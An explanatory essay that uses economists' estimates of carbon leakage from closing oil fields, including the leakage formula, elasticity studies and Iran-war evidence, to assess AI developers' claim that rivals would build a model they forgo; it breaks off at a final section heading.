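# Carbon leakage estimates as a model for claims that another AI developer would fill the gap

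## The claim that someone else will build it

Carbon leakage happens when cutting emissions in one place causes them to rise in another. For example, a smelter may move abroad after a government taxes carbon, or a competitor may pump more oil after a company shuts a field. The more emissions leak, the less a cut reduces the global total. Economists have tried to estimate leakage since the 1990s, first for international climate treaties and later for the closing of individual oil fields and coal mines.

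Some companies that build the most capable AI models say their product could be extraordinarily dangerous but build it anyway, arguing in part that a rival would if they did not. As with oil, the question is how much total output would fall if one producer stopped. If it would not fall at all, any producer would have an excuse to carry on. Economists have a method for estimating the effect for oil, and they mostly find that total output would fall by some, but not all, of what that producer would have supplied.

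### Counting what others make up

Any answer compares what happened with a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the action being judged. If a company closes an oil field, the counterfactual is the world's oil output with that field still running. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to model it or infer it from similar cases.

The *leakage rate* is the share of one producer's or region's cut that is offset by increases elsewhere. If a company withholds 100 barrels of oil a day and other companies add 60, the leakage rate is 60 percent and world supply falls by 40 barrels a day. The *replacement rate* is the AI equivalent, the share of what one developer forgoes that others make up within a stated time. If a lab cancels a model and its rivals supply four fifths of the missing capability within a year, the one-year replacement rate is 80 percent.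 The time limit is essential because the same cancellation might have a replacement rate of 10 percent after a month and close to 100 percent after three years. Without a date, the claim that "others will build it" is hard to test.

In fuel markets, leakage happens mainly through price. When one producer cuts supply, the price rises, so other producers sell more and some buyers buy less. *Supply elasticity* is the percentage change in the quantity producers offer when the price rises by one percent. If it is 0.5, a 10 percent price rise leads producers to offer about 5 percent more oil. *Demand elasticity* is the same measure for the quantity buyers want, and it is normally negative. If it is −0.3, a 10 percent price rise reduces that quantity by about 3 percent. A short formula gives the leakage rate from these two elasticities.

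*Perfect substitution* is the assumption that other producers replace every unit withheld, which is a leakage rate of 100 percent. If one producer leaves 100 barrels in the ground, others extract 100 more, and total output stays the same. This is a strong assumption because other producers pump more only when the price rises, and a higher price also puts off some buyers, so total output should fall a little. Perfect substitution holds only if buyers ignore the price altogether or if rivals can expand without limit at the old price.

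### Two kinds of leakage

Demand-side leakage begins when a region uses less fuel or taxes carbon. Some of it occurs because factories in the region become more expensive to run, and production shifts to countries without the tax. The rest occurs because the region buys less coal and oil, which lowers the world price and leads people elsewhere to burn more. Estimates of leakage from lost competitiveness under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, ranged from 5 to 20 percent and were very uncertain. The European Union gives free emission permits to industries it considers likely to move, such as aluminium. Demand-side leakage can exceed 100 percent when production moves somewhere much dirtier. It can also be negative if the policy makes clean technology cheaper, since other countries may then adopt it and cut their own emissions.

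Supply-side leakage occurs when a company or government leaves fuel in the ground and other producers respond by selling more of theirs. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Fell, Gordon and Conway estimated how much of such a cut remains after that response. They combined supply and demand elasticities from the economics literature with emissions data on 586 oil and gas fields, then ran the calculation 1.53 million times with varying inputs (a Monte Carlo analysis). Their central estimates were a net saving of 40 to 50 percent of the life-cycle emissions of each barrel withheld, and nearly 99 percent of the runs showed some saving.

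A net saving of 40 to 50 percent would mean a leakage rate of 50 to 60 percent if the replacement barrels were exactly as dirty as the withheld ones. But barrels differ in *emissions intensity*, the greenhouse gas released per unit of fuel over its whole life cycle, so the researchers needed data field by field. The 99 percent figure measures agreement among simulations that all rely on the same literature, so an error common to the published elasticities would affect every one of them.

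An AI lab that holds back resembles the closed oil field because it withdraws supply. Its customers still want a model, its chips and staff become available to others, and its rivals see an opening. Demand-side leakage better fits a national law that makes AI development more expensive at home, so that the work goes abroad. Public debate often confuses the two. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts that supporters of a moratorium on state-level AI rules in the United States ran advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". That line is a claim about what China would do if American law slowed a whole industry, and it isn't evidence about what Google would do if OpenAI cancelled one model.

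### What the developers say

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the fullest record of this reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company admitted that nobody knew how to train very powerful AI systems to behave well reliably, but gave reasons for training frontier models anyway. It argued that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. It also argued that some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI (training a model against a written set of principles), work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce the evidence.

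This argument is about access, and it would hold even if Anthropic had no competitors. Competitors matter when estimating the harm Anthropic's work might do. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to avoid a scenario in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it called the trade-off a balancing act. The size of that harm depends on the replacement rate. If others would have reached the same capability on the same date, Anthropic's work speeds up nothing. The company seems to have reasoned this way about its first model. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began deploying it when the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had shrunk.

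*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, gives a much shorter version of the claim. It describes Anthropic's position as "a calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off with safety-focused labs at the frontier than with the frontier left to developers who care less about safety.

That sentence contains a claim about quantity (the AI arrives anyway) and a claim about quality (whoever takes the vacant place will do more harm). Climate economists separate the two because if replacement barrels are twice as dirty as the ones withheld, a leakage rate of 50 percent is enough to wipe out the whole emissions cut. The AI counterpart of emissions intensity is *risk intensity*, the expected harm per unit of capability that a developer contributes. A lab convinced that its rivals are far more dangerous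 therefore does not need perfect substitution to justify carrying on. But it does need some idea of both the substitution rate and the relative risk intensity, and the constitution's "if" leaves the substitution rate open.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further and treated the technology's arrival as settled, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi quotes a later passage that calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and reads Amodei as saying outright that others will go ahead regardless.

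Eight months later Amodei called for a slowdown but kept the replacement premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first outcome follows if nobody replaces the missing lab, and the second if somebody does. This leaves out the cases in between, where a replacement comes late or incomplete and safety researchers gain some time. Yet in the same essay Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He reconciles the two through coordination. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits together, with government help, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The one step Anthropic took alone was to give outside evaluators employee-like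 access, which does not by itself give a rival any advantage.

The clearest counterfactual statement came in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the theory behind Anthropic as the idea that a company operating carefully could bring the overall risk from AI below what it would be "if we didn't exist". Much of this effect would come from other companies imitating Anthropic. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This resembles the climate case in which one region's clean technology spreads and leakage turns negative. The evidence is his own account, and he neither counts the practices that rivals adopted nor estimates which they would have adopted anyway. He also concedes an opposing effect,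 that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Other developers have made milder statements. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers across the industry increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who has taken in the stakes. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees that the industry should pace itself, while Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from public release. None of them claims that a rival would replace their own company's model, but their remarks share that claim's starting point, that a company slowing down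 alone cannot count on the others to follow. Musk also distinguishes research from public release, a difference the word "build" tends to blur. Rivals might replace a lab's research quickly and its public products slowly, or the reverse.

### The reply that a new lab adds to the total

Some critics object to the word "regardless". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) writes, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." His reason is that technology follows money, and regulation changes what makes money. If so, governments can change how rivals behave, and a company that treats that behaviour as fixed has assumed away the policy that would change it. This is a good argument against "inevitable", but a weaker one against the narrower claim about a single firm, because under today's rules the other labs might well fill a gap that they would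 leave empty under different rules.

A more direct objection is that a new lab adds a competitor to the race rather than filling a vacant place. On this view, it brings in money that would have gone elsewhere, shows other investors that the leader has competition, and pushes every rival to release sooner. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he described as a race between it and OpenAI to build systems that people may be unable to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he said, as Axios reported.

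The legal scholars' essay in Lawfare argues that competitors copy, reverse-engineer and distil AI knowledge (distilling means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one), so a company that races ahead often speeds up the companies behind it. If that effect is strong enough, the replacement rate falls below zero. Suppose a lab forgoes 100 units of capability and its rivals, with less to copy, produce 20 fewer units themselves. The total then drops by 120, and the replacement rate is −20 percent. Oil has no obvious equivalent, since pumping it in one country does not teach producers elsewhere how to pump.

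The spread of knowledge also helps the defenders' case, though, because when methods spread easily, a rival can carry on with them after the leader stops. The effect of holding back depends on how much the followers still rely on the leader at that moment, which changes over time. In one online debate about Anthropic, a critic argued that almost nobody else was near OpenAI's level in the months after it released ChatGPT, so without Anthropic it could have relied on its existing products for longer. The defender answered that one more competitor adds little pressure in a field that already has many. He also said that he had worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, but that ChatGPT's release had made the further speed-up from one more lab look much smaller. They disagreed largely about how many labs were near the frontier, which can be counted.

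### Attempts at a number

Neither Anthropic nor the other developers give a replacement rate in their statements. The people who have offered figures did so in informal online arguments, and their figures measure something slightly different.

The critic in that debate guessed that Anthropic's existence had caused, or soon would cause, two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared, and had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. He guessed this mostly because he believed OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without Anthropic. A figure in months gives information about *replacement delay*, the extra time before someone else reaches the capability that one lab did not build. Converting that figure to a share requires a deadline to measure against.

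The defender's main objection was that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. Scaling and research would have continued without ChatGPT's release, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. An early ChatGPT changed little if investors respond to how capable the best visible model is, but a lot if they respond to how long ago the public first took notice. The defender guessed that the truth lay between the two. The critic thought that early investment and talent compound, which would make his own figure a lower bound. The defender could not see how bringing forward events that would have happened anyway could speed up overall progress by more than the original few months. Both relied on their judgement about a handful of release dates.

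Another participant in these debates guessed that if an average AI company scores −100 on harm per dollar, Anthropic scores perhaps −75. If these scores measure direct harm, before accounting for replacement, each dollar Anthropic spends does 75 units of harm. Without Anthropic, average companies would do 100 units of harm for each dollar of its work that they replaced. Anthropic's presence therefore lowers total harm only if the replacement rate exceeds 75 percent.

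A third, hypothetical comparison gives a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if Anthropic builds human-level AI and a 30 percent chance if another company does. On those numbers, Anthropic should clearly build it. But the comparison assumes perfect substitution, because somebody builds the system in both cases. It leaves out the possibility that the other company would build it two years later or not at all.

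## Deriving the leakage rate from supply and demand

Economists can calculate a leakage rate for oil from the elasticities of supply and demand alone. The reasoning relies only on the fact that the price settles where producers want to sell as much as buyers want to buy.

Suppose the world produces and uses 100 million barrels of oil a day, and a company permanently closes a field that produced 1 million of them. At the old price buyers still want 100 million barrels, but producers now offer only 99 million. Buyers bid up the price until the extra oil other producers pump and the oil buyers stop using add up to 1 million barrels a day.

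Fell and colleagues averaged published estimates to get a supply elasticity of 0.42 and a demand elasticity of −0.33. With those values, each 1 percent rise in the price raises other producers' output by about 0.42 million barrels and reduces use by about 0.33 million, which closes 0.75 million barrels of the gap. Closing the whole gap takes a price rise of about 1.33 percent. Other producers then pump 0.56 million more barrels and buyers use 0.44 million fewer, so the leakage rate is 56 percent.

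### The formula

The same steps work for any pair of elasticities. Here η is the supply elasticity, ε is the demand elasticity, Q is world output, q is the small amount withdrawn, and x is the price rise as a fraction (0.01 for 1 percent).

- Other producers add η × x × Q barrels.
- Buyers cut their use by −ε × x × Q barrels, which is a positive number because ε is negative.
- Added together, these must equal the missing oil, so q = (η − ε) × x × Q.

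Solving for the price rise gives x = q / ((η − ε) × Q). Other producers therefore add q × η / (η − ε) barrels. The leakage rate L is that amount divided by q:

L = η / (η − ε)

World output cancels out, and leakage depends only on the ratio of the two elasticities. If both were twice as large, the price would rise half as much and leakage would still be 56 percent.

The supply elasticity η describes how producers respond to small changes from the current price. A field with running costs of $20 a barrel pumps at full rate whether oil sells for $70 or $71, so it adds nothing to η. The response comes from wells that are barely worth drilling, so η can be small even when world reserves are huge. Paying to close a field changes output only if the field was profitable, because an owner who was losing money on it would have shut it anyway.

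Fell and colleagues derive the formula for any number of producing regions. They assume only that supply curves slope upward and demand curves slope downward, and don't specify whether the oil market is competitive or dominated by a few large producers. The assumption about supply curves still limits the result, because a cartel that sets its output strategically may have no supply curve in the ordinary sense. It could respond to a rival's closure by pumping the same amount and selling it at the higher price.

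### When leakage reaches zero or 100 percent

Leakage is zero if η is zero, because every other producer is then already pumping all it can, and the price rises until buyers have given up the entire missing amount. Leakage also approaches zero if buyers are extremely sensitive to price, because a tiny price rise then makes them switch to something else and gives other producers little reason to expand.

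Leakage is 100 percent only with perfect substitution, which requires either that buyers ignore the price (ε is zero) or that rivals can expand without limit at the old price (η is infinite). Fell and colleagues consider both conditions implausible. With a supply elasticity of 0.42, even 95 percent leakage would require a demand elasticity of about −0.02, one fifteenth of the average estimate.

The same algebra applies to an increase in supply. An extra barrel lowers the price, and other producers pump 0.56 fewer barrels. Resources for the Future's *How Much Would Expanding Federal Oil and Gas Leasing Increase Global Carbon Emissions?* builds on this work to estimate what more drilling on United States federal land would add to world emissions after other producers cut back.

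In demand-side leakage, the price falls instead, and buyers elsewhere use more fuel. Producers who respond strongly to price reduce this leakage, because they pump less rather than sell cheaply. Böhringer and Rosendahl find in *Understanding Carbon Leakage* that leakage through the fuel market falls as the supply elasticity rises. With a supply elasticity of 0.42 and a demand elasticity of −0.33, a small region that used 100 fewer barrels would lead buyers elsewhere to use about 44 more. So evidence that producers can easily expand output raises the leakage estimate for closing a field and lowers it for taxing fuel use.

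### Where the elasticities come from

Economists infer elasticities from past price movements and from simulation models, and their results vary. Fell and colleagues began with more than 29 studies of demand, excluded those that covered only very short periods, typically a month, and took one central figure from each of the remaining 24. Many of these studies measured demand for gasoline. Crude oil accounts for about half the pump price, so a 10 percent rise in the price of crude raises the price of gasoline by only about 5 percent. They therefore halved the gasoline figures to estimate how demand responds to the price of crude.

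They then dropped three estimates as implausible (−0.04, −0.05 and −1.21) because each was more than a factor of two away from the closest estimate they kept. The remaining 21 ranged from −0.12 to −0.53. Keeping all 24 would hardly have changed the average, and would have put leakage at 55 percent. But −0.04 and −0.05 each imply leakage of about 90 percent when combined with the average supply elasticity. They therefore excluded the two results most favourable to the claim of near-perfect substitution because those results were far from the others, not because of a fault in how they were obtained.

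The literature on supply is much smaller. The researchers found only nine usable estimates, from 0.25 to 0.55, even after including some from simulation models. Brian Prest, the paper's lead author, had produced one of the nine.

Three studies estimated both supply and demand elasticities. Each study's own pair gives a leakage rate somewhat below the headline result, at 47, 49 and 52 percent. The economist Stephen Brown co-wrote all three, so they are not independent. Still, they give some reason to doubt the next step in the calculation, which assumes that the two elasticities are unrelated.

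In that step, a Monte Carlo analysis, the researchers drew one supply estimate and one demand estimate at random from their lists, calculated L, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average leakage rate was 56.9 percent. When they replaced the lists with bell-shaped distributions that had the same averages and spreads, it was 56.7 percent. They drew the supply and demand estimates separately because they saw no reason for a link between the cost of producing oil, which drives supply, and drivers' habits and alternatives to oil, which drive demand.

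The simulation draws only from the lists, so its leakage rate can range only from 32 percent, with the lowest supply estimate and the strongest demand response, to 82 percent, with the highest supply estimate and the weakest demand response. No draw could reach 100 percent, so the simulation isn't a separate test of perfect substitution. The evidence against perfect substitution comes from the demand studies, which found that buyers respond to price.

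### Replacement barrels that are cleaner or dirtier

Barrels also differ in emissions intensity. In the data that Fell and colleagues used, a barrel from the Canadian oil sands releases about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas over its life cycle, and an average barrel about 520. (The figures convert methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) For each barrel withheld, world emissions change by:

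change = −e(curtailed) + e(replacement) × L

Closing the field avoids all the emissions from each barrel it would have produced. Other producers then replace a fraction L of that barrel, and the replacement oil has its own emissions.

If average oil replaces oil from the oil sands, with leakage of 57 percent, emissions change by −650 + 520 × 0.57, or about −354 kilograms per barrel, which matches the researchers' figure of 350 after rounding. If the replacement comes from other oil sands fields, the saving falls to about 280 kilograms. Closing an average field that average oil replaces saves about 220 kilograms, or 43 percent of the barrel's emissions. The last figure is highly uncertain, with 95 percent of the simulated savings between 30 and 450 kilograms.

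Oil with above-average emissions per barrel is a good target for supply cuts. Even if average oil fully replaced a barrel from the oil sands (100 percent leakage), emissions would still fall by 130 kilograms.

Conversely, cutting production of cleaner oil can raise world emissions if dirtier oil replaces it. Light oil releases about 500 kilograms a barrel on average, and oil sands release about 650. If oil sands replaced light oil at the central leakage rate of 57 percent, closing a light oil field would still save about 130 kilograms for each barrel cut. The closure would raise world emissions only if leakage exceeded 500/650, or 77 percent.

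Net emissions fell in 98.68 percent of the simulation runs and rose in the other 20,000 or so. The runs covered nine types of curtailed oil and 17 sources of replacement, with 10,000 draws for each combination. In each run, a single randomly chosen field supplied all the replacement oil, so some runs matched one of the cleanest fields with one of the dirtiest. When the researchers used the average intensity of each type instead, emissions rose in fewer than 0.1 percent of runs. Most of the increases therefore came from extreme pairings of individual fields.

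The 98.68 percent figure is also a share of the combinations in a grid that the researchers designed, and it counts implausible combinations as much as likely ones. The grid includes the case where oil sands alone replace light oil, which the researchers consider unlikely. Anyone judging a particular closure needs to know which fields would probably respond to it.

Reversals are rare mainly because emissions per barrel are similar across oil fields. About three quarters of life-cycle emissions come from using the final product, mostly by burning it, and these vary little between fields. The differences come from extraction, refining and shipping. The result also depends on the period over which warming is measured, because methane warms the planet intensely but lasts a much shorter time than carbon dioxide. The figures above use 100 years. Over 20 years, methane counts for more, and emissions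 from oil from the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico rise from 520 to 680 kilograms a barrel, almost level with the oil sands. The estimated saving from closing a Permian field then rises from 230 to 350 kilograms a barrel if average oil replaces the lost output.

The emissions formula leaves out emissions from whatever buyers use in place of oil. Someone who switches to an electric car still causes emissions at the power station, which Fell and colleagues put at roughly a quarter to a third of a gasoline car's emissions per mile. If every buyer who gave up oil switched to electric cars at the higher rate, the emissions saved from an average barrel would drop from about 220 kilograms to about 150. The researchers regard the omission as minor, because in the past drivers had few alternatives and mostly responded to high prices by burning less. They also point out that good alternatives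 make buyers more sensitive to price, which lowers leakage, and they expect that effect to outweigh the extra emissions from power stations.

### The conditions behind the formula

The calculation treats oil as a single market with one world price, so the researchers looked for worldwide elasticities and were wary of American ones, since shale producers in the United States respond to price more than most. In practice, pipelines and refineries limit which oil can replace which. A refinery built for heavy oil can't easily switch to light oil, so closing a heavy oil field may mainly increase production at other heavy oil fields. The researchers tested this by restricting replacement to particular regions and types of oil. The results barely changed unless the replacement was exceptionally dirty, as from the oil sands, or exceptionally clean, as from Europe. Crude oil is much closer to having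 one price and interchangeable units than AI models are.

The formula is also reliable only for small cuts, because elasticities describe responses near the current price and the formula extends them in a straight line. This is reasonable for a withdrawal of 1 percent of world supply, which raises the price by 1.33 percent. By the same arithmetic, withdrawing 20 percent would raise the price by about 27 percent. At that price, companies would open fields that nobody now counts as responsive, and many more people would change how they travel. The formula does not show which response would grow more.

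In the first months after a closure, neither producers nor buyers can adjust much, so both elasticities are close to zero and their ratio is unreliable. Fell and colleagues use long-run values, arguing that traders can store oil and so shift it between periods. In an appendix, they extend the formula to many periods and get the same expression, with elasticities averaged over time. If the price of oil rises each year at the rate of interest, the early years count for somewhat more in the average. Supply and demand are both more elastic in the long run, so a longer horizon could raise or lower leakage.

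In the published version of the paper, Fell and colleagues put more emphasis on two further conditions. The cut must be permanent, and it must be additional, meaning that it would not have happened anyway. Their simulations do not account for the chance that a cut fails either condition. For a company selling carbon credits from a closed well, that chance could matter more than the leakage rate. A well that reopens after ten years has mostly delayed its emissions, whatever other producers did in the meantime.

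### If owners eventually extract everything

The formula gives a different answer if a higher price changes when producers sell their oil but not how much they sell in total. The economist Harold Hotelling introduced a model of this kind in 1931, in which the owner of a fixed stock of a mineral chooses when to extract it by comparing the profit from selling today with the profit from waiting. In most versions of the model, owners eventually extract everything.

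If a company permanently locks away 100 barrels in such a world, the price rises and other owners sell some of their oil sooner. But they can't sell more than they have, and they were going to sell all of it anyway. Over the long run, the world burns 100 fewer barrels and leakage is zero. There is still some leakage in the short run, because the oil sold sooner warms the planet earlier.

Fell and colleagues reject this model for two reasons. Studies of real mineral markets give it weak support, and it requires that all fossil fuel eventually be extracted. They think it more likely that cheap alternatives and climate policy will leave some reserves unused. In that case, a higher price makes more reserves worth extracting, so it increases the total amount extracted as well as the speed of extraction.

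Accepting Hotelling's model would have strengthened the paper's main finding by making closing fields look far more effective. If some owners do behave as Hotelling described, long-run leakage would be lower than 57 percent.

### Buying the deposits that would respond

Leakage also falls if someone prevents other producers from responding. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) proposes that a coalition of countries concerned about the climate buy foreign deposits that are barely worth extracting and leave them in the ground.

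Suppose each barrel does $30 of damage to the coalition, and the oil price will settle at $80 once the coalition has cut its own production. A foreign deposit that costs $78 a barrel to extract would earn its owner $2 a barrel. If the coalition offers $3 a barrel to leave the oil in the ground, both sides gain, because the coalition avoids $30 of damage. The two sides can agree on a price for any foreign deposit that costs between $50 and $80 a barrel to extract. An owner whose costs are below $50 earns more than $30 a barrel, so the coalition would have to pay more than the damage it would avoid.

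After these purchases, the only deposits left in foreign hands are cheap ones, which their owners will exploit anyway, and expensive ones, which they won't open even at $80. The coalition can now close its own fields and let the price rise to $80 without increasing foreign production. In the formula, η is now zero, so L is too. The coalition has to choose its purchases based on the higher price, though. If oil sells for $70 today, a deposit that costs $75 to extract is unprofitable, but the coalition must buy it too, because its own cuts would make that deposit profitable.

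Buying only some of these deposits would reduce leakage less. If the purchases halved the world supply elasticity from 0.42 to 0.21, leakage would fall from 56 to 39 percent. Fell and colleagues discuss investors who would buy oil wells, shut them and sell carbon credits for the emissions avoided. An investor who buys a productive field with low extraction costs leaves the responsive deposits with other owners, and has to subtract leakage from the credits. Harstad's coalition would instead buy the responsive deposits, which also cost less to buy because their owners expect little profit from them.

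In Harstad's model, the coalition then has no reason to tax fuel use or restrict trade, and the outcome is as good as if every country had joined the treaty. He shows this still holds when some fuels are dirtier than others, or when countries can invest in clean energy. As evidence that such deals are practical, he notes that governments already sell and license extraction rights to foreign companies. He also cites a 1987 deal in which Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation paid $100,000 for Bolivian foreign debt with a face value of $650,000. In return, Bolivia agreed to protect almost 4 million acres of forest and grassland.

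The model depends on a fixed, known set of deposits, but Harstad acknowledges that owners can add to it in practice. A higher fuel price gives countries more reason to search for new deposits, which they could exploit or sell to the coalition. It also gives them reason to invest in cheaper extraction, which could turn an unprofitable deposit into one whose output responds to the price. He suggests the coalition might also pay countries to promise not to search, but that promise is hard to enforce.

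Countries may also prefer being paid to paying. In a simplified version with identical countries, Harstad finds that only two would join the coalition if it had to compensate each outside country in full, compared with three if countries could not trade deposits. If it had to compensate only the fuel producers, every country might join, provided that demand responded weakly to price compared with supply. A government that has sold a deposit on its territory could also seize it later. Where that is likely, Harstad suggests that the coalition lease the deposit and pay the owner not to extract the fuel for the time being.

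## Measuring how producers respond to a higher price

The estimate that other producers replace 56 percent of a closed field's oil depends on a supply elasticity of 0.42. Fell and colleagues point out that nobody can trace the oil withheld at one well to its replacement elsewhere. Economists instead study how producers react when the price changes for some other reason, and assume they would react the same way to a price rise caused by a closure.

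Records of price and output can mislead because each affects the other. If drilling becomes cheaper, companies drill more, and the extra oil pushes the price down. The records then show more drilling at lower prices, which could wrongly suggest that higher prices reduce drilling. Researchers therefore look for price changes that began outside the industry they are studying. They also have to decide how long a period to study, because producers can respond far more in ten years than in one month.

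### Drilling new wells

Newell and Prest (2017), in *The Unconventional Oil Supply Boom*, studied about 164,000 onshore wells drilled between 2000 and 2015 in five states that produce nearly 60 percent of American oil. They distinguished conventional oil from tight oil, which companies extract by drilling sideways through dense rock such as shale and fracturing it. Companies could respond to a higher price by drilling more wells, bringing drilled wells into production sooner, or pumping more from wells already running.

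To measure how drilling responds to price, the researchers compared the number of wells started each quarter with the revenue a new well could expect, based on futures prices (the prices traders agree today for oil delivered later). Cheaper drilling might have moved the oil price, so they used only the part of each quarter's price change that moved with an index of industrial raw materials, which mostly follows world demand. A 1 percent price rise led companies to start about 1.6 percent more tight oil wells and 1.2 percent more conventional wells over roughly a year. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between the two types could be due to chance. A cruder check gives a similar ratio of 1.3, since the oil price fell by 46 percent and American drilling fell by about 60 percent between the third quarters of 2014 and 2015.

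The other two routes added little. By their estimates, doubling the price from $50 to $100 a barrel would barely shorten the wait between drilling and first production. In wells already running, a 1 percent price rise increased output by 0.12 percent for tight oil and reduced it by 0.02 percent for conventional oil. Underground pressure largely sets the flow from a running well, and operators who try to change it risk permanently losing some of the oil.

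The response to price therefore comes almost entirely from new wells. A tight oil well produces about nine times as much as a conventional one in its first full month and 4.6 times as much over the longer run. Newell and Prest combined these results to simulate a lasting price rise from $50 to $80, starting from conditions in 2015.

| Time since the price rise | Extra US output (million barrels a day) | Implied supply elasticity | Leakage rate with a demand elasticity of −0.33 |
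|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0.09 | 22% |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 0.23 | 41% |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 0.38 | 53% |
| 5 years | 3.0 | 0.57 | 63% |

The extra output comes from the simulation, and the other figures are calculated from it. The elasticity is that output as a share of American production in 2014, 8.8 million barrels a day, divided by the 60 percent price rise. The leakage rate is overstated because it assumes that every producer in the world responds as American ones do, and shale companies react faster than most. It also holds buyers' response fixed, although that grows with time too, so leakage would climb less steeply than the table suggests. Even so, the average elasticity of 0.42 falls between the two-year and five-year values, and using it to predict the first six months would give a badly wrong result.

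### The Iran war as a test

A *natural experiment* is an outside event that changes conditions for some actors and so lets researchers measure their response. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, closed. Pipelines took some of the oil to other ports, but about 15 percent of world supply left the market, more than twice the peak loss in the 1973 oil crisis. The American oil price rose from an average of $61 a barrel in the preceding months to a peak of $115. Shale companies in Texas had not caused the increase, so any extra drilling or pumping would be a response to it.

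In *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil*, Kilian and Patel (2026) checked published elasticities against data from the war that nobody had used to estimate them. The average oil price rose about 52 percent from February to March, or 42 percent measured as a logarithmic change. Shale output rose by 0.75 percent, so the elasticity was 0.02. In the Permian Basin, which produces 65 percent of American shale oil, it was 0.01. The Woodford basin, which produces less than 1 percent of the total, had the highest elasticity, 0.20.

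Kilian and Patel assumed that without the war output would have stayed flat in March, as forecasters had expected. If output would have grown slightly anyway, the true response was even smaller. They also calculated the elasticity by comparing March to May with the previous three months, after smoothing out the effect of a January storm that had briefly cut production, and again got 0.02. Their price rise for that period, 61 percent in logarithmic terms, looks too large because it implies an average price of about $112, when the price peaked at $115 and was lower in March. But a rise of 45 percent would still leave the elasticity below 0.03.

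Other economists had reported much higher elasticities. Bjørnland, Nordvik and Rohrer (2021) estimated 0.3 to 0.9 from wells in North Dakota, and Aastveit, Bjørnland and Gundersen (2026) estimated 0.62 from a broader set of wells. With an elasticity of 0.62, producers would have added 2.4 million barrels a day in March, but they actually added about 0.07 million.

Both teams agreed that output hardly reacts to today's price alone. Their high figures come from a second term, the gap between today's price and the futures price for delivery in three months. If traders expect the price to fall, a company has reason to sell quickly, perhaps by finishing wells it had drilled and left. But 0.62 is the response if the futures price does not move, and futures prices usually rise along with today's price. In March 2026 the three-month price rose by about 33 percent, again in logarithmic terms. Kilian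 and Patel put that into the other team's equation and got 0.12. This removes most of the disagreement, although 0.12 would still have meant about 0.5 million extra barrels a day, roughly seven times the extra output companies produced.

### Why output barely moved

This is mostly because getting oil out of the ground takes time. Kilian and Patel used satellite records of 21,299 wells finished in 2023 and 2024 and found a median of 5.7 months between a drilling rig's arrival and the first oil. Only 0.8 percent of the wells took less than a month. Finding a suitable rig and bringing it to the site usually adds another month or two. In a survey of 79 oil executives in June 2022, when oil cost about $120 a barrel, the most common estimate of the time needed to raise production was four to six months, though more than half said they needed longer than six months. Small companies were quicker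 than the large ones that pump most of the shale oil.

Companies also keep a stock of wells that they have drilled but not yet fractured. Finishing one of these is faster than drilling a new one, with a median of 1.4 months from the crew's arrival. There were 2,357 of these wells in February 2026. To reach an elasticity of 0.62, companies would have had to finish more than 12,000 within a month. Even an elasticity of 0.12 would have required about 2,400, more than the whole stock. The stock instead grew slightly in March, to 2,381.

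The expected price was the other reason. A shale well's output peaks in its second month and falls to a fifth of that peak in less than two years. A company deciding whether to drill therefore cares about the price from about six months ahead until a year or two after that. At the end of March, oil for delivery in 2027 cost close to the $67 that buyers had paid just before the war. Companies could not lock in the high price for the period when a new well would be producing, so they had little reason to drill.

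Drilling delays would slow producers' response whatever had raised the price, just as an AI lab has to wait for chips whatever its reason for ordering them. But permanently closing a field raises the price for good, so companies would not expect the rise to fade. The war is therefore strong evidence about the first few months but weak evidence about later years. Kilian and Patel limit their conclusion to the first month and quarter.

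Their result fits the earlier simulations, in which a lasting $10 price rise added at most 50,000 barrels a day in the first three months. But it comes from a single event, so it has no margin of error, and the data stop in May 2026 and cover only American producers. Saudi Arabia, the usual example of a country that can raise output within weeks, ships much of its oil through the strait that the war closed, so the event could not be used to measure how producers with idle wells normally respond.

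With so little new production, the world made up for the lost oil by drawing on stocks and using less. American tankers carried 38 percent more crude abroad in April than in March, mostly to Asia, while American wells pumped barely more than before. The extra cargoes must have come mainly from storage or from oil that American buyers would otherwise have used. Anyone who looked only at exports would have thought that new production was rapidly replacing the lost oil.

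### Taxes and the search for new fields

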